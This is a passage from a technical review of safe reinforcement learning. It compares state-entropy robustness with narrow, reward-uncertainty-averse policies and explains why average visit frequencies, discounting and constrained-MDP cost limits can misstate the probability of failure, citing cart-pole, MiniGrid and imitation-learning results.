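All five studies take the unsafe states as given, either as limits on position, speed and angle or as the outlines of obstacles. In the cart-pole task with blocks of unknown effect, a barrier function for the ends of the track would have kept the cart on the track but let it spend any amount of time on a harmful block. Neither calibration nor statistical verification would have revealed the harm. Calibration measures errors in predicted motion, and the blocks did not affect the motion, while statistical verification counts only violations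 of specified limits.

An engineer who cannot list the hazards could draw a boundary around the states an expert visits and prove that the system stays inside it. This boundary would exclude safe states that the expert never had a reason to visit. The proof would also not test the most important assumption, that the states inside the boundary are harmless, which only the expert's judgement would support.

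## Whether a wide or a narrow range goes with robustness

Keeping a system within the states an expert visits makes sense if unfamiliar states are the main danger. But a policy that always follows the same path may have no alternative when something blocks it, so some researchers train policies to visit a wide range of states for robustness. Other methods for robustness produce policies that keep to a narrow range, such as the maxmin policy that held the cart in the gap between two blocks of unknown value. The two approaches differ mostly in what their designers expect to change after training.

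### State entropy and worst-case rewards

The most detailed theoretical case for breadth comes from Ashlag and colleagues, who analysed training that adds state entropy to the reward. A parameter α, called the temperature, sets how much the entropy counts. They prove that for any policy with normalised occupancy d,

lowest expected reward = E[r] − α [log S − H(d)] − ε.

Here E[r] is the policy's expected reward per step under the original reward function, S is the number of states, and ε limits how far the reward function may change. Since log S is the highest possible entropy, the term in brackets measures how far the policy is from visiting all states equally.

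The lowest value is taken over a specific set of reward functions. Let Δ(s) be the amount by which the reward in state s falls, averaged over the policy's actions there. The set contains every reward function for which

α log [(1/S) Σ exp(Δ(s)/α)] ≤ ε.

Raising the reward in some states allows larger cuts in others. The worst choice is Δ(s) = ε + α log [S d(s)], which cuts the reward most where the policy spends most of its time. For the expert on the five-cell track, with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the reward falls by 0.447 in each of the two cells where the expert spends 40 per cent of its time, and rises by 0.247 in each of the two where it spends 10 per cent. The expert loses 0.31 per step on average. A policy that visited all five cells equally would lose 0.1 per step in its own worst case.

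The temperature α also determines which reward changes the set includes. When α is close to zero, the reward can't fall by more than ε in any state. As α grows, the set expands towards all reward functions that fall by at most ε on average across the states, so a large loss can be concentrated in a few states.

Many training methods instead add policy entropy, which favours choosing actions more randomly. The corresponding worst-case reward penalises the actions a policy chooses often in each state, however rarely it visits that state. Ashlag and colleagues argue that policy entropy therefore tends to scatter behaviour around one main path, while state entropy encourages a policy to use several good paths.

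The equality is limited because Δ(s) averages over the policy's own actions, so the set of reward functions can differ between policies. If the reward depends only on the state, the set is the same for every policy, and training with state entropy produces a true maxmin policy for that set.

### Weaker guarantees when the dynamics change

For changed dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues prove only a lower bound:

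lowest expected reward ≥ exp(E[log r] − α [log S − H(d)] − ε).

If d′ is the policy's occupancy under the changed dynamics, the bound covers all dynamics for which

α log [(1/S) Σ (d(s)/d′(s))^(1/α)] ≤ ε.

The proof rewrites the reward under the changed dynamics as a reweighted average over the original visits. It then uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and applies the reward theorem to the logarithms of the occupancies.

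The bound requires positive rewards, and it can be loose. If every step earns a reward of 1, no change in the dynamics can lower the expected reward, but the bound for the five-cell expert is only 0.73 with the same α and ε as before. A more even spread of visits would raise the bound without improving the worst case. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature generally makes it looser, although policy entropy often helped in their experiments.

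The same constant reward shows why entropy cannot solve dynamics-robust problems in general. Suppose a penalty or bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics always equalled the difference between ordinary and worst-case reward. With a constant reward, this difference is zero for every policy, so it would have to be zero as well. Any exact correction must therefore depend on the reward, which neither state entropy nor policy entropy does. The proof rules out only an exact equality, so entropy could still help in a particular task.

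Entropy regularisation can also make the worst outcomes worse. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth of runs. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for any temperature, fraction and amount, there is a task in which the best entropy-regularised policy has a CVaR lower than that of the ordinary optimal policy by that amount.

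Their proof uses a choice between a certain return and a gamble with a slightly lower average. Suppose the certain return is 10, and the gamble gives −1,000 with probability 0.1 and about 122 otherwise, for an average of 9.99. The ordinary optimal policy never gambles. The regularised policy gambles in about half its runs, because the gain in entropy outweighs the 0.01 difference in average return. About 5 per cent of all runs then return −1,000, and the CVaR at 10 per cent is −495 instead of 10. A larger possible loss, balanced by a larger possible gain, lowers the CVaR further. Such a task has to be built for the purpose, but it has a pattern that matters for safety, in which a rare disaster barely affects the average return.

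### Blocked paths, scattered obstacles and a moved goal

Ashlag and colleagues tested trained policies in MiniGrid, a library of small gridworlds, and in Pusher, where a simulated arm pushes a puck to a goal. They compared training without entropy, with policy entropy, and with state entropy plus some policy entropy for stability. For each kind of entropy, they used the largest amount that lowered performance in the unchanged task by less than 5 per cent. They trained with 25 random seeds and ran each policy for 200 episodes.

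In MiniGrid, the agent learned to cross an empty 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The changes came only in testing.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Long wall in a random column of the grid | State entropy clearly best |
| Seven obstacles scattered at random | Both kinds of entropy helped, with policy entropy slightly ahead |
| Goal moved to a random cell | Both helped, state entropy more, especially when the new goal was far from the old one |
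| Wall between the puck and its goal (Pusher) | State entropy clearly best |

In Pusher, raising the temperature improved success with the wall in place until the benefit levelled off. To test whether policy entropy was responsible for the improvement, one policy continued training with state entropy alone. It kept its return and state entropy, and performed about as well with the wall as before.

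The results support visiting a wide range of states when a change blocks the usual path, but the lower bound does not explain them. A wall makes the cells it covers unreachable. If the policy used to visit any of them, the ratio d(s)/d′(s) is infinite and the changed dynamics lie outside the set. In addition, the bound is zero in MiniGrid because most steps earn no reward.

The tests also leave out the kind of harm that narrow policies are meant to avoid. An obstacle could stop the agent, but unfamiliar cells carried no hidden penalty, so an agent that wandered through new states risked little more than a delay.

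The benefit also depends on how many runs the training algorithm uses for each entropy estimate. Suppose two equally long routes lead to a goal. A policy that alternates between them covers both over many runs but only one in each run. Estimating entropy from a single run therefore gives no reward for alternating, and it favours a policy that always takes the longest possible detour. In Pusher, the researchers divided batches of 32 runs into groups and estimated entropy separately for each group. With groups of four, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy when the wall was present. Performance without the wall hardly changed, so testing only the original task would not reveal the loss.

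*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) avoids these estimates by computing high-entropy policies from the leading eigenvectors of a transition matrix. Its experiments measured exploration in deterministic gridworlds, so it is unclear whether the method preserves robustness in a task like Pusher.

### Demonstrators who had to search

A wide range of states can also come from the expert. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people guide a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes. The "blindfolded" experts saw camera images in which a mask hid the hole, so they had to search for the right angle by moving the peg. The researchers then used behavioural cloning to train policies on recordings that kept the full images. Because a search depends on what the expert has already tried, the cloned policies had memory.

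The blindfolded experts turned the arm through an average of 24.7 per cent of a full circle (89 degrees), compared with 13.7 per cent (49 degrees) for experts who could see the hole. With the angles sorted into 20 intervals, the state entropy was 3.45 for the blindfolded experts and 3.18 for the others. These values must be in bits, since the maximum entropy for 20 intervals is 3.00 nats. The difference is modest, equivalent to visiting about 11 intervals equally often rather than about 9.

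The difference in success was much larger. In one experiment, the researchers trained on square and star-shaped pegs and tested on a plus and an ellipse, with 24 attempts per shape. They also tried adding random noise to the experts' images instead of masking the hole.

| What the demonstrator saw | Successful demonstrations | State entropy | Robot's success, plus | Robot's success, ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
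| Full image | 100% | 3.17 | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 3.26 | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 3.39 | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 3.46 | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 3.52 | 100% | 96% |

State entropy rises from each row to the next, but success does not. The heaviest noise and the mask produced nearly the same entropy, yet the robot's success on the plus was 21 per cent with the heaviest noise and 100 per cent with the mask. Poor demonstrations explain part of the drop at the heaviest noise, where many of them failed, but not the drop at a noise level of 170, where 95 per cent still succeeded. So entropy alone is a poor guide to which demonstrations will generalise, since an aimless search can cover as many angles as a useful one.

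Blindfolded experts also take more steps, which gives the cloned policy more data. Zisselman and colleagues controlled for this in a maze game in which blindfolded players saw only their immediate surroundings. Cloning 2,000 blindfolded runs, about 103,000 steps, gave an average score of 6.37 on new mazes. Cloning 4,608 ordinary runs, about 115,000 steps, gave 3.65, so the extra steps do not account for the advantage.

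Their theory offers a different explanation. The bound on the cloned policy's loss in new tasks contains a term that grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of demonstrated tasks and I measures how much information about the particular task enters the expert's decisions. Hiding information from the expert lowers I, and halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. The bound contains no measure of coverage. On this account, the blindfolded experts' wide range is a by-product of a search procedure that works for many pegs.

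### Agents that seek varied futures

The maximum occupancy principle makes variety the whole objective. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose agents with no outside reward. At each step, such an agent earns

α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action),

and it maximises the discounted sum. The weights α and β set the value of varied actions and of unpredictable results. This objective differs from the state entropy of an occupancy measure because it adds up the uncertainty of each step along the path.

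An absorbing state, such as a fallen pole, allows no further variety, so its future value is zero. With α = 1, β = 0 and five available actions, each step adds at most log 5, or 1.61 nats. At γ = 0.99, the agent therefore loses up to 161 nats of future entropy if it falls, so it avoids falling without an explicit penalty.

On a cart-pole that allowed the pole to lean up to 36 degrees, the variety-seeking agent swung the pole from side to side and used a wide range of positions. A second agent, which received a reward of 1 for each step it survived, kept the pole close to upright. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explain that this is the safest place because it is furthest from a fall. The second agent's range stayed narrow even when they made it take occasional random actions, at a rate chosen to match the two agents' average lifetimes. The need for this adjustment suggests that the narrow policy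 would have survived longer without the random actions.

Seeking variety can also conflict with survival. In another version, the cart's motor sometimes failed on the right half of the track. Agents with a larger β spent more time there because the results were less predictable, and some settings shortened their lives considerably. Seeking variety also doesn't protect an agent from harms that leave its future choices intact. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the blocks affected only the reward, so a variety-seeking agent would have had no reason to avoid them.

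Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023), in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, found a similar trade-off in a method that rewards varied paths alongside the task. For a simulated swimmer, returns improved as the weight on variety rose from 1 to 100, then fell above 100 as spreading out began to outweigh swimming. The method's guarantees of consistent results also require that the agent can always return to earlier states. A four-legged robot that flips onto its back cannot return to them, and its results varied more when it had to learn in one continuous run.

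### Unfamiliar states with unknown costs

Narrow policies usually come from uncertainty about the reward. A planner that maximises the average over possible reward functions ignores this uncertainty, as *Inverse Reward Design* points out, because it behaves as if the average function were the true one. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* instead maximises

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

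Here CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction of possible reward functions, rather than the worst fraction of runs. Suppose a shortcut crosses unfamiliar ground worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, while the familiar route is worth 0. The shortcut's average return is 0.4 and its CVaR at 10 per cent is −5, so the robot takes it only if λ is above 0.93. This compromise responds to a common criticism of maxmin policies, that they can be too pessimistic because they are chosen using only the worst possible reward function, however improbable.

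Other experiments produced similar caution. In a driving task from *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), policies more robust to reward uncertainty drove more slowly in a new environment and hit fewer obstacles, while non-robust ones almost always drove at full speed. Some of the candidate reward functions treated collisions on the road like collisions in the ditch, and this was enough to make the robust policies avoid both. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) learns a single reward function that steers a robot away from terrain whose value the demonstrations leave uncertain.

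### What the disagreement comes down to

Both approaches can be called robust to changes in the reward, but the changes are different. In the entropy theorem, the worst-case reward falls most in the states the policy visits often. In the maxmin experiment, the largest possible penalties were in places the expert had avoided or never seen. The following example gives each cell of the five-cell track a reward of 1. One column applies the entropy theorem with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The other leaves cells 2 to 4 unchanged but lets the reward in cells 1 and 5 take any value between −1 and 1.

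| Policy | Worst case in the entropy theorem | Worst case with cells 1 and 5 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in cell 3 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Divides its time equally among cells 2 to 4 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Divides its time equally among all five cells | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The widest policy ranks best in one column and worst in the other, and both rankings are valid. Readers can therefore infer little about a policy's range from the word "robust" unless they know which changes are possible.

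A choice between two routes puts the same trade-off in terms of probabilities. A policy takes the usual route in most runs and an unfamiliar one in a fraction x of them, and it does not react to what it meets on the way. Reaching the goal is worth 1, and something blocks the usual route with probability b. The unfamiliar route is always open, but with probability c it carries a hidden cost L. The expected return is

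(1 − b) + x(b − cL).

A wide range is better if b is greater than cL. With a 10 per cent chance of a blockage and a 1 per cent chance of a hidden loss, the two risks balance when the loss is ten times the value of reaching the goal. An engineer may be able to estimate b from experience with the system, but c and L are hard to estimate because they concern states that nobody has tried.

Exploration before deployment could reveal some of these costs, but maximising state entropy is an unreliable way to explore. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with a start state and two end states. One action always leads to the end state that reveals which of two possible worlds the agent is in. The other leads to a random end state and reveals nothing. At γ = 0.9, the informative action gives a state entropy of 0.33 nats and the random one gives 0.95, so a policy that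 maximises state entropy chooses the random action and does not learn which world it is in.

The cart-pole with two blocks could separate the effects of blockage and hidden cost within one task. Researchers would train a maxmin policy that stays in the gap between the blocks and several others with increasing state entropy, all with similar returns on the unchanged track. They would then test each policy with the motor either normal or weakened in the gap, and with the blocks either harmless or costly, in all four combinations. If visiting a wider range of states protects a policy that loses its usual place, the wider policies should drop the pole less often when the motor is weak and the blocks are harmless. The narrow policy should do better when the motor is normal and the blocks are costly. When the motor is weak and the blocks are costly, varying the cost would show the level at which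 the advantage switches between the wide and narrow policies.

Testing one more policy would show whether the benefit comes from visiting a wide range of states in use or from practice in many states during training. This policy would train with state entropy at first, then without it until it settled in the gap. If it still recovered when the motor weakened, practice in many states would be enough, and the cart could avoid the blocks in normal operation.

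## Whether average visit frequencies can bound the chance of failure

The share of time that a policy spends in the hazard set is a natural measure when harm builds up step by step. When a single visit is already a failure, as with a collision or a fall, an engineer needs the chance that a run enters the hazard set at all, and occupancy does not determine this chance. Suppose that, in episodes of 1,000 steps, one policy enters the hazard set every time and leaves after one step, while another enters in only 1 per cent of episodes but stays for 100 steps each time. Both spend an average of 0.1 per cent of their steps in the hazard set, but the first is 100 times as likely to enter it during an episode.

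### The expected-visits inequality

Occupancy does set an upper limit on the chance of failure. Let N be the number of steps that an episode spends in the hazard set. Now take a variable that is 1 if the episode enters the set and 0 if it does not. This variable is never larger than N, so its average is never larger than the average of N:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

E[N] is the expected undiscounted number of visits, which equals the hazard set's share of all steps multiplied by the episode length. The inequality holds for any policy and any dynamics, even if the steps are not independent.

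How loose it is depends on how long the visits last. E[N] equals the chance of entering multiplied by the average number of hazard steps in the episodes that do enter, so

P(N ≥ 1) = E[N] / E[N | N ≥ 1].

Both policies in the example have an expected count of 1. Dividing that count by 1 gives 100 per cent for the first policy, and dividing it by 100 gives 1 per cent for the second.

An expected count of 1 or more therefore gives no useful bound, because the inequality then allows any chance up to 100 per cent. If E[N] is 0.01, at most 1 per cent of episodes enter the hazard set, but in a 1,000-step episode that count is only 0.001 per cent of the steps. This share is too small to see on a plot like the ones Huang and colleagues drew for the cart. Even a bar that holds 0.1 per cent of the steps is hard to see, and in 500-step runs it corresponds to an expected count of 0.5. The chance of entering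 could then be anywhere from 0.1 per cent, if each run that enters the set spends all its steps there, to 50 per cent, if each spends only one step there.

The inequality becomes an equality when a failure ends the episode and counts once, since N is then either 0 or 1. The standard cart-pole works this way. But the engineer has to divide the failures by the number of episodes, not the number of steps. In the earlier example, where four of 100 cart-pole runs fail early, the failure rate is 4 per cent, but the failures make up only 0.008 per cent of all steps.

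If a run can leave the hazard set after entering it, counting entries instead of steps spent inside gives a tighter limit on the chance of failure. The expected number of entries is still a weighted sum over the ordinary occupancy. Each state-action pair outside the set contributes its expected visits times the probability that the next state is inside, and the chance of starting inside is added to the total. The second policy has 0.01 expected entries per episode, which equals its chance of failure. The limit is loose again for a policy that enters and leaves the set many times in one run.

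### How discounting hides late failures

The inequality requires undiscounted visit counts, but most of the theory and many training algorithms use discounted ones. At γ = 0.99, a visit at step 500 has a weight of 0.0066. A policy that fails at step 500 in every run therefore has an expected discounted count of 0.0066, and anyone who mistook this for the undiscounted count would conclude that at most 0.66 per cent of runs fail.

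The discounted count is an upper bound on the chance of entering the hazard set before a random stop, because discounting is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ after each step. At γ = 0.99, such runs last 100 steps on average. Carpin, Chow and Pavone (2016), in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria*, argue that undiscounted totals suit most robot tasks better, because a task ends at an unknown time and its costs do not shrink as it goes on.

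Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out the correction. If T is the last step of the episode,

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ γ⁻ᵀ × (expected discounted visits).

For T = 500 and γ = 0.99, the discounted count must be multiplied by 152 to bound the chance of failure. The same correction applies to a common type of limit that divides the permitted chance of failure evenly among the steps and discounts both the visits and the allowance. In a 500-step episode with a target of 1 per cent, meeting such a limit guarantees a failure rate of at most 1.3 per cent at γ = 0.999 and at most 30 per cent at γ = 0.99. A tighter limit restores the target but makes the policy more cautious. Mestres and colleagues still used discounting in their robot experiments because training worked better with it.

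### Limits on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process puts an upper limit on the expected total of one or more costs. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and describe it as the prevalent one in safe reinforcement learning. When the task is small and its transition probabilities are known, it is a linear program over the occupancies x(s, a), like the one for apprenticeship learning. The program is to

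maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d,

with the flow equation and x(s, a) ≥ 0 as further constraints. Here r is the reward, c the cost and d the limit. If c is 1 in the hazard set and 0 elsewhere, d limits the expected visits. The units of d must match those of x. Kushwaha and colleagues normalise x so that it sums to one, but write the total cost without dividing by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a limit meant for the discounted total would then be 100 times too loose.

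When expected visits to the hazard set are limited, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a fast route gives a reward of 10 and spends one step in the hazard set, while a slow route gives 6 and avoids it. With a limit of 0.1 expected visits, the best policy takes the fast route in 10 per cent of runs and averages a reward of 6.4. The only fixed choice within the limit is the slow route, which gives 6.

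Large tasks rule out the linear program, so most algorithms turn the limit into a price. They subtract λc(s, a) from the reward, train a policy, measure its expected cost J and update the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d)),

where α is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare. In the example it settles around 4, where both routes are worth 6. At exactly that price the algorithm has no preference between them, which is why it needs a random mixture to hit the limit.

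Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that a limit on average cost can permit a violation in every run. In the two-policy example, a limit of one expected visit per episode accepts both policies. Lowering the limit to δ visits ensures, by the inequality, that at most a fraction δ of episodes fail, but this limit is stricter than necessary. With δ = 0.01, it rejects the second policy, which fails in exactly 1 per cent of episodes, because that policy's expected count of one visit is 100 times the limit.

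Chen and colleagues show that this strictness reduces the reward by at most about λδ, where λ is now the penalty per unit of the hazard set's share of time. Their proof assumes that the algorithm can represent every possible policy. At δ = 0 the two requirements coincide, because neither allows any run to enter the hazard set. For small positive δ the loss may still matter, since the penalty can rise as the limit tightens.

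They also found a way to train directly on the probability of a safe run. The difficulty is that this probability depends on a product over all the steps, whereas ordinary policy-gradient methods handle sums. In a simulated moon landing, the lander had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout, with a target of 95 per cent safe runs. The average shares of safe runs, from 200 test episodes for each of ten training runs, were:

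| Training method | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on average cost | 89.0% |
| Limit on probability, basic gradient | 93.3% |
| Limit on probability, lower-variance gradient | 95.3% |

The second and third methods earned similar rewards, so the gain in safety did not come from giving up reward. A policy that met the strict average limit would have been safe in at least 95 per cent of runs. The observed rate was 89.0 per cent, so either the limit was looser than that or the training failed to enforce it.

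Average costs are still widely used. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists them beside limits on the probability of a high total cost and limits that must hold at every step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the expected total and states that individual runs may exceed it. The paper also guarantees that, with high probability, every policy chosen during learning meets the limit. This probability refers to the learning process, so a 95 per cent guarantee does not mean that 95 per cent of runs are safe.

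Mestres and colleagues' theory covers both kinds of constraint, but training on the probability of a safe run tended to stall, perhaps because the signal was sparse. They instead trained with a smoothed average cost, which already rises as the robot approaches the boundary of the safe set, and then measured the share of episodes with any violation. On a humanoid squatting task, their method had fewer such episodes than two established constrained algorithms. Ordinary PPO with a safety penalty did about as well once the researchers had tuned the penalty's weight, but the suitable weight varied greatly between tasks.

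### Limits on the density of each state

Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put limits on the occupancy itself. Every state s has a lower and an upper limit on its density ρ(s), which is the expected discounted number of visits:

ρ_min(s) ≤ ρ(s) ≤ ρ_max(s).

A limit on one state's visit frequency is the same as an ordinary cost constraint with a cost of 1 in that state. Limiting visit frequencies directly is useful when very many states need different limits, because each state would otherwise need its own cost function and estimate of future cost.

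The algorithm gives every state a bonus, which it adds to the reward when the density is too low, and a penalty, which it subtracts when the density is too high. It trains a policy on the adjusted reward, runs the policy to estimate the densities, updates the bonuses and penalties, and repeats. On a continuous state space, it estimates density by spreading each visit over nearby states. Qin and colleagues prove that the bonuses and penalties approach their best values to within an error that depends on how imperfect each round of training is.

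In the main test, electric vehicles drove through a map of Manhattan with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. The vehicles had to keep enough charge without crowding the stations, and these aims conflict because charging for longer adds to the crowding. Over ten trials, the density method and three algorithms based on average costs all met the energy requirement. Only the density method kept the stations within their limits, and it also earned the highest reward. In other tests, it kept a motor from spending too much time at high temperatures, spread pesticide over five regions with different requirements, and generally earned more reward than the other methods on five standard benchmark tasks.

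Average density works well for pesticide because the dose on a field is the sum of all the passes over it. It works less well for charging stations because each simulated vehicle drove alone. The test used 2,000 separate episodes to represent 2,000 vehicles, so it does not show how many would arrive at a station at the same time. For the motor, many short warm spells and one long spell that burns out the winding can both satisfy the same limit on hot states.

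Qin and colleagues treat safety as the special case in which no density lies outside the safe states. If the true density there is zero, the probability of failure is also zero. With any positive limit, the expected-visits inequality applies again, and the limits for individual cells add up. A hazard set of 100 cells, each allowed a density of up to 0.001, could have a total density of up to 0.1. The algorithm also occasionally exceeded its limits in the first rounds of training, which matters if training takes place on a real machine.

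### Adding memory to the state

Average visit frequencies don't show which events happened in the same run, but adding a memory variable to the state can restore this information. For the chance of failure, one bit is enough. It starts at 0, changes to 1 when the run enters the hazard set and never changes back. The share of runs that end with the bit at 1 equals the chance of failure, which in the two-policy example is 100 per cent for the first policy and 1 per cent for the second. This share is an occupancy over the state with the bit included, so a linear program can limit it directly.

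Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, find optimal policies in this way. The solution is exact when there are finitely many states and actions. A task that requires reaching a target without entering the hazard set needs a variable with three values, to record whether the run has failed, has succeeded or is still under way. The optimal policy can be a random choice, made once at the start of the run, between a policy that does better on the control objective and a safer one.

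Such policies can behave in ways their designers would not want, because they can lower their cost by failing as often as the limit permits. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), an earlier study of the same problem, calls them potentially "controversial". *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one action has zero cost and always fails, while another has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the task requires a success rate of only 25 per cent, the lowest-cost policy deliberately takes the always-failing action in half of its runs.

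Their remedy is to count only the costs of safe runs, so that failing early no longer lowers the measured cost. They tested it on a simulated delivery robot that had to arrive safely in at least 60 per cent of runs. The standard policy sometimes gave up and otherwise took a long, safe route, at an average cost of 21.8 per successful run. The revised policy reduced this to 19.7, but its failed runs could have high costs. Computing the revised policy requires tracking the accumulated cost as well as whether the run has failed.

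Other kinds of memory record order and timing. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) uses counters for requirements such as reaching a place within a set time and then staying there. Each counter records how recently a condition held, or how many steps in a row it has held.

Adding the accumulated cost to the state also makes it possible to calculate tail risk, because the occupancy at the last step then gives the probability of every possible total cost. Carpin and colleagues used this method to minimise CVaR for the slowest 5 per cent of runs. Their simulated robot had to cross a building by a deadline, and faster moves were more likely to fail and waste time. Under the policy with the lowest average time, 61 of 1,000 runs reached or passed the deadline. Under the CVaR policy, fewer than 30 did, although the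 average time was longer.

The price of memory is the number of states, because every value of the memory needs its own copy of the original state space. The following sizes are for the cart on a grid of 10,000 cells:

| What the memory records | Values | Enlarged states |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run has failed | 2 | 20,000 |
| Failed, under way or succeeded | 3 | 30,000 |
| Three timing requirements over 10 steps each | 5,184 | 52 million |
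| Accumulated cost in 100 levels | 100 | 1 million |
| Accumulated cost in 250,000 levels | 250,000 | 2.5 billion |

The third row follows the construction of Kalagarla and colleagues, which multiplies together the numbers of values the counters can take. Three counters have 12 values each, and a final marker has three. The last row shows the effect of requiring accuracy. Carpin and colleagues round costs much as Lazzati and Metelli round rewards, so keeping the total error below 1 over 500 steps requires a unit of 0.002. If a step can cost up to 1, the total then has 250,000 levels. In episodes of fixed length, the best action also depends on the time left, which multiplies the figure in every row by the number of steps.

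The single bit therefore adds little computation, and an engineer who needs only the chance of failure has little reason to rely on the inequality when the model is small enough to solve. The bit is unnecessary if failure already ends the run. Tail risk and complicated timing requirements are much harder to compute exactly.

### Failures too rare to observe

Engineers usually estimate the chance of failure from test runs. If a policy fails with probability p in any one episode, the chance that it completes 1,000 independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.003. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of episodes, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a failure.

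Steps in the same episode depend on one another, so counting steps is no substitute for counting episodes. A thousand episodes of 1,000 steps contain a million steps, and treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 0.0003 per cent for the hazard set's true share. But a failure that lasts a whole episode could still happen in 0.3 per cent of episodes, which would make the hazard set's share 0.3 per cent, a thousand times that limit.

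Long, rare visits also make the average unreliable. In 100 test episodes, the second policy in the example has a 37 per cent chance of never entering a hazard state, which would make its estimated occupancy of those states zero. The standard error of its average count is about 1, as large as the expected count. For the first policy, one episode is enough to give the right average. The failure rate also remains uncertain after a few failures have been observed. Four failures in 100 runs, the most that Huang and colleagues accepted for the cart-pole, are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9 per cent, at the same level of confidence.

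Rare failures slow down training for the same reason. If an algorithm aims for a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and tries 100 episodes per update, a policy exactly at the target has no failures in about 90 per cent of updates, and the algorithm lowers the penalty for failure each time. A single failure gives an estimated rate of 1 per cent, so the algorithm raises the penalty sharply. The guarantee of Mestres and colleagues requires far larger samples. With their error probability set at 5 per cent per update, estimating the chance of a safe run to within 1 percentage point would take about 88,000 episodes per update, and estimating how to improve it would take more. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this condition.

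An invariance proof can rule out failures that no sample contains, if its model is correct. Without such a proof, a limit estimated from test episodes holds only if those episodes resemble the ones in later use and the policy is fixed before the test begins. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that all fail in 0.3 per cent of episodes, tests each one 1,000 times and keeps any that never fails. Each policy has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The team would have to test the policy it keeps on 1,000 new episodes before claiming the 0.3 per cent limit for it.

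## Whether visits in one environment predict behaviour in another

Test episodes describe a policy only in the environment where they took place, however many are run. An occupancy measure depends on both the policy and the environment, because both affect which state comes next. For example, the two-state cart spends more of its time at the edge under the same policy if returning becomes less likely. Two policies that match on one track may therefore differ on another. A learner can also fail in the same environment where its expert succeeded, because small errors can take it to states the expert never visited.

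### Small errors that grow

Behavioural cloning measures a policy's error only on the expert's states. Once the policy runs by itself, each action affects the next state, which affects the next action. Suppose the cart is 0.001 units off the expert's path and the policy's response makes the deviation grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step. After 50 steps the deviation is 0.001 × 1.2⁵⁰, or 9.1 units. If the deviation instead shrank by a tenth at each step, it would never exceed 0.01 units, even with a new error of 0.001 units at every step.

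Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this growth can happen even in very stable systems. They assume continuous states and actions, a smooth and deterministic expert, and deterministic dynamics that the learner does not know. The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each and cannot interact with the system. The system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. In each case, the gap between two runs that start in different states is at most Cρᵗ times its original size after t steps, where ρ is less than 1, and the effects of different actions fade at the same rate.

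The main result concerns "simple" policies, which depend only on the current state, respond to it smoothly and add at most the same random noise everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which some algorithm can copy the expert's actions on the expert's own states to within an error of about ε. Yet for any algorithm that produces simple policies, there is a task in the family where the policy's expected extra cost is at least a constant times

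min(1.05ᴴ ε, 1/(ML²)),

where L limits how steeply the policy's response can change with the state and M limits how sharply it can bend. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the system is unstable when left alone, the factor can be 2ᴴ, up to a fixed ceiling. In that case no policy avoids the growth, even with memory, provided that the state has enough coordinates.

Two systems from the proof show where the growth comes from. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and a control u acts on x. With one choice of the proof's constants, the next value of x is 1.2x + 0.3y + u in the first system and −0.95x + 0.3y + u in the second. Both systems are stable without control, the first because a deviation in x changes y, which then pulls x back. In the demonstrations, x stays at zero and the expert applies u = −0.3y in both systems, so the learner cannot tell from the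 data which system it is controlling.

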